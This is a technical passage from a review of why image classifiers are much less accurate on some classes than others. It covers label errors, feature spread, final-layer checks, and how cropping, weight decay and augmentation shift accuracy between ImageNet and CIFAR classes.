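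Changing only the wording of a prompt can move a class from one end of the ranking to the other. SigLIP 2 reached 84% on "polecat" with a template that describes the animal as origami, and no more than 52% with any other template, although ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. Only about a third of the "polecat" labels are correct, so the 84% is mostly agreement with wrong labels. "Canoe" is hard because its training images show various boats, including canoes, but its validation images show only kayaks. Neither class's accuracy is a good measure of how recognisable a polecat or a canoe is.

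Label errors also affect zero-shot models more than networks trained on ImageNet, which can learn patterns in its labels. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 ImageNet classes and rescored several models. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points for GPT-4o, a multimodal chatbot model, and by 3.0 points for the largest SigLIP 2, but fell by 0.1 points for EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet. EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points. The GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024, so newer models may do considerably better.

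These gains in overall accuracy do not show whether the newer models still have classes at 0%. To find such classes, an auditor has to calculate per-class accuracy with the class names and templates that the deployed system uses, since different wording can change which classes do worst.

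## Finding the cause in the features

A ranking of classes shows an auditor which ones are hard for a network but not why. The next step is to find which part of the network causes the errors. If the final layer puts the borders between classes in the wrong place, the auditor can retrain that layer alone, which takes little compute. If the features of two classes overlap, no border can separate them completely, and the auditor has to improve the features.

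### Checks on the final layer

Cui and colleagues ran four checks on networks trained on ImageNet. They began with the length of the weight vectors, because the score of a class depends on it:

$$z_k=\|\mathbf{w}_k\|\,\|\phi(x)\|\cos\theta_k$$

Here θₖ is the angle between the class's weight vector and the picture's features. If the weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" are both at 60 degrees to a picture's features but the one for "dog" is 20% longer, "dog" gets a 20% higher score, and the classifier chooses it over "cat". Short weight vectors could therefore explain low recall. But in the ResNet-50 whose class accuracies ranged from 100% to 16%, all the weight vectors had about the same length. Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern for a ResNet-50.

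The next check concerned the directions of the weight vectors. Two classes whose weight vectors point almost the same way get almost the same scores, so hard classes might be expected to lie close to others. For each class, Cui and colleagues averaged the cosine of the angles between its weight vector and those of all the classes:

$$\text{CMA}_k=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\frac{\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}_j}{\|\mathbf{w}_k\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_j\|}$$

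A lower value means larger angles. Most hard classes had lower values than easy ones, so their weight vectors were further from the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that training pushes the weight vectors of similar-looking classes apart, but that accuracy stays low if the features barely change. Zhu and colleagues later cited this measurement as showing larger angles for easy classes, the reverse of what the original paper reports.

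An average over 1,000 classes can hide the fact that one class is very close to another. For example, "screen" could be far from 998 classes but very close to "monitor". In one ordinarily trained network, Zhu and colleagues found that the two closest weight vectors were only 58.4 degrees apart. If all the vectors had been evenly spaced, the angle would have been about 90 degrees.

The other two checks took the trained final layer out of the comparison. In one, Cui and colleagues classified each test picture by a vote among the 20 training pictures with the most similar features. In the other, they trained networks with a fixed final layer, whose weight vectors all have the same length and are all at the same angle to each other. The cosine of that angle is

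$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

which gives 120 degrees for three classes and just over 90 degrees for 1,000. This is the largest angle that every pair can have at once. Because the final layer was fixed, training could change only the features.

The class gap remained extreme in both checks, and Cui and colleagues concluded that it comes from the features. They plot per-class accuracy for these checks but don't give a measure of the gap, so a modest narrowing would be hard to see. Their conclusion also may not hold for every class. In the SigLIP 2 study described earlier, many classes gained or lost 30 to 50 points when the features stayed the same and only the method of turning them into an answer changed.

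### The final layer on long-tailed data

With long-tailed data, the final layer contributes to the unequal accuracy. Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, and found that common classes had longer weight vectors and higher accuracy than rare ones. They then kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer, drawing pictures from all classes equally often. The weight vectors became more even in length, and accuracy on the rare classes rose.

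Correcting the scores alone can also help. Logit adjustment, which can be applied after training, subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from its score. Zhu and colleagues report that on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the hard third of classes from 5.4% to 15.6% and overall accuracy from 37.7% to 41.9%, while accuracy on the easy third fell from 69.6% to 66.9%. The hard third was still far behind, so the final layer was not the only problem.

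### Model prediction bias

To explain how the features come to be poor, Cui and colleagues introduced a measure they call model prediction bias. It adds up the probability that a network gives to a class on pictures that belong to other classes. For class *k*,

$$G_n[k]=\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq k}p_k(x_i),\qquad G_p[k]=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}p_k(x_i)$$

The first sum is the prediction bias, or false-positive mass. The second is the probability the class receives on its own pictures, or true-positive mass. Their lemma states that when training has converged,

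$$G_n[k]+G_p[k]=n_k$$

where *n*ₖ is the number of training pictures in the class. The proof is short. For one picture, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class *k* is *p*ₖ − 1 if the picture belongs to the class and *p*ₖ if it does not. If these derivatives add up to zero over the training set, the total probability given to the class equals its number of pictures.

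Convergence guarantees a zero sum only if the final layer adds an adjustable constant to each class score, as it does in many networks, and that constant is exempt from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The lemma also covers only training pictures, so on test pictures a network can give one class more total probability than another.

The lemma explains why prediction bias is associated with high accuracy on long-tailed data but low accuracy on balanced data. The table gives invented figures for four classes.

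| Class | Training pictures | False-positive mass | True-positive mass | True-positive mass per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed data, common class | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0.80 |
| Long-tailed data, rare class | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Balanced data, easy class | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Balanced data, hard class | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0.60 |

The common class has more false-positive mass than the other long-tailed class, but it has so many pictures that its true-positive mass per picture is still high. When classes are the same size, more false-positive mass always means less true-positive mass.

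Cui and colleagues go further and say that false positives overwhelm the learning of hard classes and so cause their low accuracy. The lemma does not support this, because it is an accounting identity and equally implies that a low true-positive mass requires a high false-positive mass. The two masses would add up in the same way whether a class was hard because of wrong labels, blurred images or a close resemblance to another class.

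The identity helps explain the close correlation that Pukowski and Osmani found between recall and precision on balanced data. If a network gives each label about as often as the class occurs, a class with many missed pictures must also have its label wrongly given to many other pictures. Results on the ImageNet validation set fit this. For Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50, the share of pictures missed differed by up to 84 points between classes, and what the paper calls the false positive rate differed by up to 78 points. The paper presumably uses that term for the share of answers with a given label that are wrong. A false positive rate of 78% in the usual sense would require about 39,000 wrong answers for one label, and the network made only about 11,100 errors in total.

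Cui and colleagues measured which classes ViT-B wrongly assigned probability to, separately for images from the easy, medium and hard thirds of classes. The model showed little bias on images of easy classes, a slight bias towards medium and hard classes on images of medium classes, and a clear bias towards other hard classes on images of hard classes. This pattern does not follow from the lemma. On ImageNet-LT, by contrast, predictions for images of all classes were biased towards the common classes. Hard classes in balanced data are therefore mostly confused with each other, so an auditor should look for causes in groups of similar classes.

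### How widely a class spreads

Features can be poor because two classes have similar averages or because the pictures of a class are widely scattered around their average. Most of the research has been on the scatter, or feature spread. Zhu and colleagues measure it as the mean squared distance from the class average:

$$s_k^2=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\|\phi(x_i)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

where **μ**ₖ is the average of the features of class *k*. With a closely related measure, Cui and colleagues found that hard ImageNet classes spread more than easy ones in a ResNet-50. They attribute this to the more complex scenes in which hard classes appear.

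In theory, such differences could disappear with enough training. In an idealised pattern called neural collapse, all the pictures of a class end up with the same features, and the weight vectors become equally long and evenly spaced. Zhu and colleagues found nearly complete collapse on MNIST, where the spread *s*ₖ averaged 0.00075 times the length of the class average. On ImageNet the ratio was about 0.33. The weight vectors were equally long, as predicted, but the angles between them were uneven.

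They say the difference arises because ImageNet is a much harder task, and because normal training ends early and uses altered copies of the pictures, which add variation within each class. But when they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, the difference in spread between easy and hard classes widened steadily as training went on.

### A model with two classes

Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, worked out how spread affects error in a simple case. The features of each of two classes follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

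$$\mathbf{x}\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mathbf{m},\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_y),\qquad y\in\{-1,1\}$$

The class averages are at −**m** and +**m**, and each class has its own covariance matrix **Σ**, which describes how widely its features vary in each direction. The classifier has a weight vector **w** and answers with the sign of **w**ᵀ**x**. Its error on class *y* is

$$\text{error}_y=Q\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{m}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_y\,\mathbf{w}}}\right)$$

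where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. The fraction is the distance from the class average to the border, measured in standard deviations of the class along the direction of **w**. The distance is the same for both classes because the border runs midway between them, so any difference in error comes from the spread.

Only spread across the border matters. The eigenvalues of **Σ** are the variances of a class along its main directions of variation, and together they form its spectrum. If both classes vary along the same directions **v**ⱼ, with variances λⱼ, the difference between their errors grows with

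$$\left|\sum_j\left(\lambda_j^{(-1)}-\lambda_j^{(1)}\right)\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v}_j\right)^2\right|$$

If the border is a vertical line, large horizontal variation will move pictures across it, but no amount of vertical variation will.

So far we have taken the weight vector as given, but in practice training determines it from pictures of both classes. The main theorem of Kaushik and colleagues covers this case. It assumes a linear classifier and classes that vary along the same directions. It gives the exact error of each class in the limit where the number of training pictures *n* and the number of features *p* both grow without bound at a fixed ratio. Calculating these errors requires solving an optimisation problem in 12 scalar variables, regardless of the number of features.

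Kaushik and colleagues applied the theorem to three kinds of difference between classes of equal size. Its predictions matched simulations with 1,000 training pictures and 500 features. First, they multiplied all the variances of one class by the same factor. That class's error rose steeply, but the other's rose too, because both classes share one weight vector.

Next, they varied the proportion of large variances in one class while keeping it at half in the other. Both classes had their lowest errors when the first class had no large variances, but the gap between their errors was smallest when the proportions were equal. Reducing the spread of one class can therefore lower both classes' errors and still widen the gap.

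Finally, they moved the class averages further apart only along directions in which one class varied little and the other a lot. Accuracy improved on both classes, but faster on the class that varied little in those directions. Once the averages were far enough apart, the accuracy gap narrowed again.

### The price of equal errors

A one-dimensional example shows how the position of the border divides the errors between two classes. Suppose two classes have the same number of pictures. The narrow class has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the wide class has an average of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. With the border at 0, as in the model above, the error rate is *Q*(2) = 2.3% for the narrow class and *Q*(1) = 15.9% for the wide class.

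Moving the border towards the narrow class reduces the average error. The best position *t* is where both classes are equally likely:

$$2e^{-2(t+1)^2}=e^{-(t-1)^2/2}$$

The solution between the two averages is *t* ≈ −0.17. The errors are equal at *t* = −1/3, where the border is the same number of standard deviations from both averages.

| Position of the border | Error on the narrow class (%) | Error on the wide class (%) | Average error (%) |
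|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway) | 2.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| −0.17 (lowest average error) | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| −0.33 (equal errors) | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The border with the lowest average error gives the wide class two and a half times the error of the narrow one. Maximising average accuracy can therefore require unequal accuracy, even when nothing has gone wrong in training. For every 1,000 pictures of each class, moving the border to equalise the error rates prevents about 30 errors on the wide class and adds about 43 on the narrow one. Better features would avoid this trade-off. If the standard deviation of the wide class fell to 0.5, a border at 0 would give both classes an error of 2.3%.

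With many training pictures, a vote among nearest neighbours approaches the border with the lowest average error, so it would show a gap in this example too. Cui and colleagues' checks on the final layer therefore show that a gap remains with a neutral final layer, but not that every final layer would leave one. When features overlap, the final layer still determines which class's pictures are misclassified.

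The example also shows a weakness of model prediction bias. A classifier that knew the exact probabilities would give pictures of the narrow class an average probability of about 0.87 for their own class. The figure would be the same for the wide class, because with two equally large classes, the average probability given to the wrong class must be the same for both. Yet the two recalls would be 95.2% and 87.9%. When there are more than two classes, prediction bias can differ between them, but because it can miss a gap in recall entirely, an auditor should calculate recall directly.

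### Spread in 11 pretrained networks

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether spread predicts accuracy in 11 networks pretrained for ImageNet, including ResNets, vision transformers and newer designs without self-attention. For each class, they calculated the eigenvalues of the features, sorted them from largest to smallest and fitted a curve:

$$\lambda_i=a\,i^{-b}$$

The parameter *a* describes the overall level of the variances, and *b* describes how quickly they fall off. The table gives correlations with per-class accuracy for five of the networks and their average for all 11.

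| Network | Best single eigenvalue | Level *a* | Rate of decay *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.62 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.63 | −0.63 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | −0.76 | −0.75 | −0.01 |
| MLP-Mixer | −0.78 | −0.77 | 0.05 |
| Average of all 11 | −0.69 | −0.68 | 0.00 |

Classes with more spread had lower accuracy in every network, while the rate of decay was almost unrelated to accuracy. The average correlation with *a* was stronger on CIFAR-10, at −0.82, but it is less certain because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

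A correlation of −0.68 means the level of the variances accounts for about 46% of the differences in accuracy between classes. The true figure may be lower. Kaushik and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for the single-eigenvalue column from the same validation pictures they used to measure accuracy. If the 50 pictures of a class happen to be unusually varied, its spread goes up and its accuracy probably goes down. Fifty pictures can also vary in at most 49 directions, whereas the networks have between 384 and 2,048 features. The single-eigenvalue column is further biased because it reports the strongest of many correlations.

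Kaushik and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which networks have large class gaps. Their spectral quantile score sorts the classes by spread and divides the 100th value by the first:

$$\text{SQS}=\frac{s_{100}}{s_1}$$

They compared the score with the gap between the 100 best and 100 worst classes, divided by mean accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.90 across the 11 networks. This time they estimated the spread from training pictures, so the result does not depend on using the same pictures twice. But with only 11 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.97, and several of the networks are closely related. The score also ignores the other 900 classes. It may help an auditor choose between pretrained networks, but it cannot replace per-class accuracies.

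### Cause or symptom?

In the formula for two Gaussian classes, spread causes error. But a network learns its own features, so a wide spread might only be another sign that it has failed to learn a class. Kaushik and colleagues call spectral imbalance one of the factors behind performance gaps between classes and say they do not yet know how training produces the imbalance.

Some studies draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. In *Revealing Bias Formation in Deep Neural Networks Through the Geometric Mechanisms*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the curvature, number of holes and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions of variation) of the cloud of points that each class forms in the features. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers ten times each, on datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Classes with higher values of each property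 tended to have lower accuracy, and they concluded that differences in these properties help to cause the accuracy gap between classes. But they measured the features after training, so the same correlations would appear if learning a class badly made its features more complicated.

Wrong labels can also produce spread and errors. If a share *q* of the pictures labelled with a class really show another, and the average features of the correctly and wrongly labelled pictures are a distance *D* apart, the wrong labels alone add *q*(1 − *q*)*D*² to the spread of the class. When 24% of the labels are wrong, as may be true of "tiger cat", this adds about 0.18*D*².

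Comparing networks on the same class gives better evidence that spread matters, because the pictures and labels stay the same. For every ordered pair of their networks, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether the first network's advantage in accuracy was greater on the classes for which its features spread less. The result was statistically significant at the 95% level for 98 of the 110 pairs. However, the tests are not independent because the pairs overlap, and the networks differ in many ways besides spread.

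Experiments that change the spread would be even more convincing. Zhu and colleagues' MR² provides some support, since its penalty on large spread raised accuracy more on hard classes than on easy ones.

Part of the difference between classes exists before any training. Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class directly from the images. The values differed across the CIFAR-10 classes and stayed fairly stable with fewer images or heavy added noise. Poor learning cannot have caused these differences, because the estimates involve no trained network. However, a class can vary in many ways unrelated to its resemblance to other classes, so a high intrinsic dimension does not by itself explain low accuracy.

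The formula for two classes depends on the distance between the class averages as well as on spread, and with many classes this distance differs from pair to pair. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the volume that a class occupies in the features had an absolute correlation of 0.54 with accuracy. Including distances to other classes raised it to 0.79, as Kaushik and colleagues report from earlier work. Their own measure reached 0.83 without using distances, but ten classes are too few to settle which measure is best. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) reviews this line of research and describes work on the root causes as limited.

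### Would more pictures of hard classes close the gap?

Cui and colleagues suggest that hard classes have too few pictures to cover how much their members vary. A network may then learn the backgrounds in those pictures instead of the object and confuse the class with others that appear in similar scenes. If so, the same number of pictures does not cover every class equally well, and hard classes need more.

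Eser and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. To bring the error on a class down to ε, the number of training pictures has to be at least of the order of

$$n_k\sim\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d_k}$$

where *d*ₖ is the intrinsic dimension of the class. Halving the error would then take about 32 times as many pictures for a class with five dimensions and about 1,000 times as many for one with ten. The theorem assumes that no two classes overlap, so enough pictures would eventually remove all errors and the gap with them.

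The Gaussian model leads to the opposite answer because its classes overlap. In the one-dimensional example, the border with the lowest average error leaves errors of 4.8% and 12.1% even with unlimited data. More pictures can help only if the network learns better features from them, and even better features cannot separate classes that contain the same kind of picture. More pictures would probably help a network tell boys from girls in CIFAR-100, at least where the small pictures show enough detail, but would do little to help it tell "sunglass" from "sunglasses".

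In experiments so far, changing the training pictures has closed only part of the gap between classes. Pukowski and Osmani removed easy pictures from the easier CIFAR classes and added pictures to the harder ones. Adding copies of existing pictures, or blends of them made with SMOTE, made almost no difference. Adding new pictures from a diffusion model (an image generator) reduced the gap in recall between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 points on CIFAR-100. Generated pictures tend to be easier than real ones, so adding real pictures might reduce the gap more.

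An auditor can test whether more pictures would help a particular class by training networks on a quarter, half and all of its pictures, with the other classes unchanged. If the class's recall still rises between half and all of the pictures while its precision holds steady, more pictures are likely to help. If recall rises but precision falls, the network may just be giving that label more often.

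## How data augmentation and weight decay shift accuracy between classes

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing images, tends to raise average accuracy but can lower accuracy on individual classes by 20 percentage points or more. Weight decay can also raise accuracy on some classes and lower it on others.

### Random crops and weight decay

The standard augmentation for ImageNet is the random resized crop. Each time a training picture comes up, the program cuts out a rectangle at a random position and stretches it to a fixed size. For a picture *h* pixels high and *w* pixels wide, Kirichenko and colleagues give the sides of the rectangle as

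$$\sqrt{s\,h\,w\,r}\;\times\;\sqrt{s\,h\,w/r},\qquad s\sim U[s_{\min},\,1],\quad r\sim U\!\left[\tfrac34,\tfrac43\right]$$

Here *s* is the share of the picture's area the crop keeps, *r* sets the crop's shape, and *U* means every value in the range is equally likely. The smallest share, *s*ₘᵢₙ, is usually 8%. Crops then keep 54% of the picture on average, but about a quarter keep less than 30%. Raising *s*ₘᵢₙ to 60% makes the augmentation milder, and at 100% there is no cropping. Random crops rarely repeat, so the network cannot easily memorise the pictures.

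Weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss *L*:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, regardless of the images, before the usual gradient update. Weights that do little to reduce the loss therefore shrink towards zero.

Random crops and weight decay are forms of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers choose *s*ₘᵢₙ and γ by training with several values and keeping those that give the highest average accuracy on held-out images, which a few classes barely affect. When Kirichenko and colleagues lowered *s*ₘᵢₙ from 60% to 8% for a ResNet-50, average accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.7% to 76.8%. Average accuracy rose by 2.5 points across 950 classes and fell by 5.2 points across the other 50. The losses on those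 50 classes lowered the ImageNet average by only 0.26 points.

### Losses on single classes

Balestriero and colleagues were among the first to measure this effect in detail. They trained ResNet-50 with random cropping and varied the smallest crop from 100% of the image down to 8%. As they allowed smaller crops, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Each class lost 22 points, or 11 of its 50 test pictures. These are extreme cases, since Balestriero and colleagues' significance test found evidence of harm in only a few per cent of classes.

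They also varied the strength of weight decay and of dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Again, some classes gained accuracy while others lost it. Cropping can remove the object from a picture, but weight decay does not change the pictures, so missing objects cannot be the only reason regularisation affects classes differently.

The next table shows the share of classes for which the same test rejected the hypothesis that regularisation raises accuracy. By chance alone, the test would reject it for at most about 5% and 1% of classes.

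| Network | Regularisation | Rejected at 95% confidence (%) | Rejected at 99% confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | weight decay | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | weight decay | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | weight decay | 78.8 | 63.9 |
| ViT-Small | random crops | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Weight decay seems to have harmed many more classes than cropping did. But if it lowered accuracy on nearly four-fifths of the classes in ConvNeXt-Tiny, it probably lowered the average too, and a developer tuning for average accuracy would have rejected that setting. The result is therefore weak evidence that tuning sacrifices a few classes to benefit the rest.

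### Transfer to iNaturalist

The effect of cropping can carry over to another dataset. Balestriero and colleagues took their ImageNet networks, kept the features fixed and trained a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on class 8889 fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops. Only the ImageNet training differed between the networks, so the loss must come from the features.

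A developer who picks the pretrained network with the best average ImageNet accuracy may therefore get one that does poorly on the classes that matter in the new task. However, class 8889 is one striking example out of 10,000, so we can't infer from it how large the effect usually is.

### Crops that lose the label

Balestriero and colleagues explain the losses from cropping by whether a crop still shows what its label names. Let *f*\* be a function that gives the true label of any picture, and let *T*(*x*) be a random crop of picture *x* with label *y*. If some crops no longer show the labelled object, then

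$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f^*(T(x))\|^2>0$$

A network *f* that fits every training crop perfectly has

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f(T(x))\|^2=0$$

and so must differ from *f*\*. It has learned to give some pictures the wrong label.

Six pretrained networks were tested on crops of different sizes to see which crops still match their labels. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than 30% of the picture. Some classes kept their accuracy with only 8% of the picture, while others began to lose it at around 50%. These limits were nearly the same for all six networks, so combining their predictions would not remove the difference between classes.

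The same crops can therefore unbalance a balanced dataset. Suppose the network can recognise one class only from crops that keep at least half of the picture, but can recognise another from any crop. If crops keep between 8% and 100% of the picture, about 46% of the first class's crops are useless. Its 1,300 pictures then supply about 700 useful examples in each pass through the data, compared with 1,300 for the other class.

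In an experiment with five networks per setting, Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that lose accuracy, but those classes still lost accuracy at the same pace as before. They suggest that cropping constrains the whole network, and that exempting 1% to 5% of the classes hardly changes this constraint.

### How much of the loss is label error?

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the cropping experiment with ten networks at each of ten cropping strengths and scored them with both the original labels and ReaL labels, which allow several correct answers per picture. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels lost 5 points on average, but only 1 point under ReaL labels. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37 with ReaL labels, and no class lost more than 11 points.

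Some of the shrinkage comes from how they chose the classes. They picked the 50 with the largest losses under the original labels, so almost any other set of labels would make those losses look smaller. They also measured each loss as

$$\Delta a_k=\max_s a_k(s)-a_k(8\%)$$

where *a*ₖ(*s*) is the accuracy on class *k* when the smallest crop is *s*. This can never be negative, so even a class that cropping does not affect will usually show a small loss from random variation.

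For the class "barn spider", the measured effect of cropping depends on which labels are used. Its accuracy under the original labels fell from 63% to 47% when the smallest allowed crop shrank from 70% to 8% of the image, but its accuracy under the ReaL labels was highest with the strongest cropping. The ReaL result is not conclusive either, because ReaL labels are unreliable for fine-grained animal classes.

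Kirichenko and colleagues then left out the animal classes and sorted the confusions that stronger crops had made more common. They grouped them by how similar the two classes are in meaning and how often their labels occur together. Each example in the table gives the true class first and the network's prediction second. The last two columns compare the default crops with whichever other setting gives the largest difference.

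| Type of confusion | Share of confusions (%) | Example | Increase in this confusion (points) | Decrease in the reverse confusion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 53 | mailbag → purse | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Co-occurring | 21 | academic gown → mortarboard | 18.4 | 7.0 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | sunglass → sunglasses | 13.0 | 22.4 |
| Unrelated | 10 | bath towel → pillow | 4.4 | 0.6 |

Stronger cropping mainly changed whether the network preferred "sunglass" or "sunglasses", and either name is acceptable. Most of the accuracy lost on "academic gown" seems to come from confusion with "mortarboard". Bath towels and pillows are different things and do not appear in the same pictures, so label ambiguity cannot explain why the network confuses them.

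The last column also shows that a loss on one class can come with a larger gain on another. Stronger crops increased the rate at which the network mistook threshers for harvesters by 6.6 points, but reduced the rate of the reverse mistake by 16.4 points. An audit of threshers alone would miss the improvement on harvesters.

Class size may also affect the outcome. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training pictures, 21% were among the 50 classes that cropping harmed most under either the original or the ReaL labels. Together, these two lists of 50 cover at most 10% of ImageNet's classes, so the smaller classes appear in them about twice as often as chance would predict. However, the smaller classes' average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with stronger crops.

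### The class that absorbs the errors

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a class often loses accuracy because of how augmentation changes the training images of a different class. For example, a small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but still be labeled "car". The network then learns to classify wheels as cars, which lowers accuracy on the "wheel" class.

The best answer depends on how often each class produces a given view. If both classes have the same number of pictures, the ideal probability of "wheel" for a view *x* is

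$$p(\text{wheel}\mid x)=\frac{d_{\text{wheel}}(x)}{d_{\text{wheel}}(x)+d_{\text{car}}(x)}$$

where *d* is how common the view is among the crops of each class. Suppose that close-ups of a wheel with a little bodywork make up 4% of the wheel crops and 1% of the car crops. The probability of "wheel" is then 80%. If stronger crops raise the share among cars to 6%, the probability falls to 40% and the network answers "car".

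If the developer stops cropping the wheel pictures, such close-ups may become rarer in the wheel class. If they made up only 2% of the class, the probability of "wheel" would fall further, to 25%. This could explain why accuracy on the 50 harmed classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0% when Kirichenko and colleagues removed the crops from those classes.

They had more success when they weakened the crops for the classes that absorb the errors. To find these classes, they counted two kinds of mistake. A false negative for a class is a picture of that class to which the network gives another label, and a false positive is a picture of another class to which it gives this label. They picked the 10, 30 or 50 classes whose false positives had risen most with stronger crops, and gave each class *l* the setting with the fewest mistakes of both kinds:

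$$s_l^*=\arg\min_s\left[\text{FP}_l(s)+\text{FN}_l(s)\right]$$

All other classes kept the default crops. The count includes false negatives because removing the crops completely could make the network worse at recognising the class itself.

| Smallest crop | All classes (%) | 50 harmed classes (%) | Other 950 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| 60% for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
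| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 10 absorbing classes | 76.7 | 55.0 | 77.8 |
| Adjusted for 30 absorbing classes | 76.7 | 55.5 | 77.8 |
| Adjusted for 50 absorbing classes | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Adjusting the crops for 50 classes recovered almost half of the accuracy that the harmed classes had lost between the 60% and 8% settings. It lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas using milder crops for every class lowered it by 2.1 points. With the 50-class adjustment, the network classified about 60 more images correctly in the harmed classes and about 114 more incorrectly in the others.

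Exempting too few classes may not be why the earlier remedy failed. Kirichenko and colleagues also changed the crops for only 1% to 5% of the classes, and accuracy rose. The choice of classes seems to matter more than the number changed.

The method also worked on a small vision transformer, ViT-S, where adjusting ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. With ReaL labels, adjusting 30 classes of the ResNet-50 raised accuracy on the classes with the largest ReaL losses from 70.7% to 72.3%. But the same validation images were used to choose the classes, set the crops and measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new images.

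### Why the hard third still gains

Cui and colleagues were more favourable towards augmentation and concluded that it helps hard classes most. They tested four methods. AutoAug applies a learned mixture of operations such as shifts and rotations, and Cutout blanks out part of a picture. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each picture fills. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

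| Dataset and augmentation | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AutoAug | +0.9 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| ImageNet, Mixup | +0.5 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| ImageNet, CutMix | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet, all three | +1.4 | +2.5 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAug | −0.5 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Mixup | −0.9 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CutMix | 0.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
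| CIFAR-100, Cutout | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.4 | +1.2 |

Individual classes can lose a lot of accuracy despite these gains, because their losses barely change the average of a whole third. Even if all 50 classes that lost 5.2 points to stronger crops were in the hard third, they would lower its average by only 0.8 points, which the other 283 classes could offset by gaining 0.9 points each.

The two groups of researchers also varied different things. Cui and colleagues added augmentations without testing different crop sizes, and their CIFAR-100 baseline already used random crops. Mixup and CutMix change the label along with the image, so they partly avoid the problem of labeling a crop "car" with full certainty when it shows only a wheel.

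The type of augmentation cannot explain the whole difference, though. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Mixup raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on some classes, mostly because the model confused them with other classes in the same superclass. RandAugment, which chooses its operations at random, raised ViT-S's average accuracy on ImageNet by about 0.5 points but lowered it by about 4 points on a minority of classes.

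The benefit to the hard third of classes also depends on the measure. By percentage reduction in errors, hard classes benefited least from using all three augmentations on ImageNet. The number of errors fell by 13% on hard classes, 16% on medium ones and 23% on easy ones.

On CIFAR-100, regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference, because the baseline WideResNet was also used to rank the classes. It could raise accuracy on the hard third of classes and lower it on the easy third by up to about 1.5 points each. That could explain much of the Mixup result, but not CutMix's 3.8-point gain on the hard third.

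### Other datasets and networks

Later work confirms that augmentation affects classes unequally, but whether it widens the overall accuracy gap between classes depends on the dataset. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without random crops on five datasets. They define the gap as the best class's accuracy minus the worst class's, but their figures appear to be the gap between the best and worst tenths of classes.

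| Dataset | Change in the gap with crops (points) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mini-ImageNet | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | −3.0 | 0.5 |
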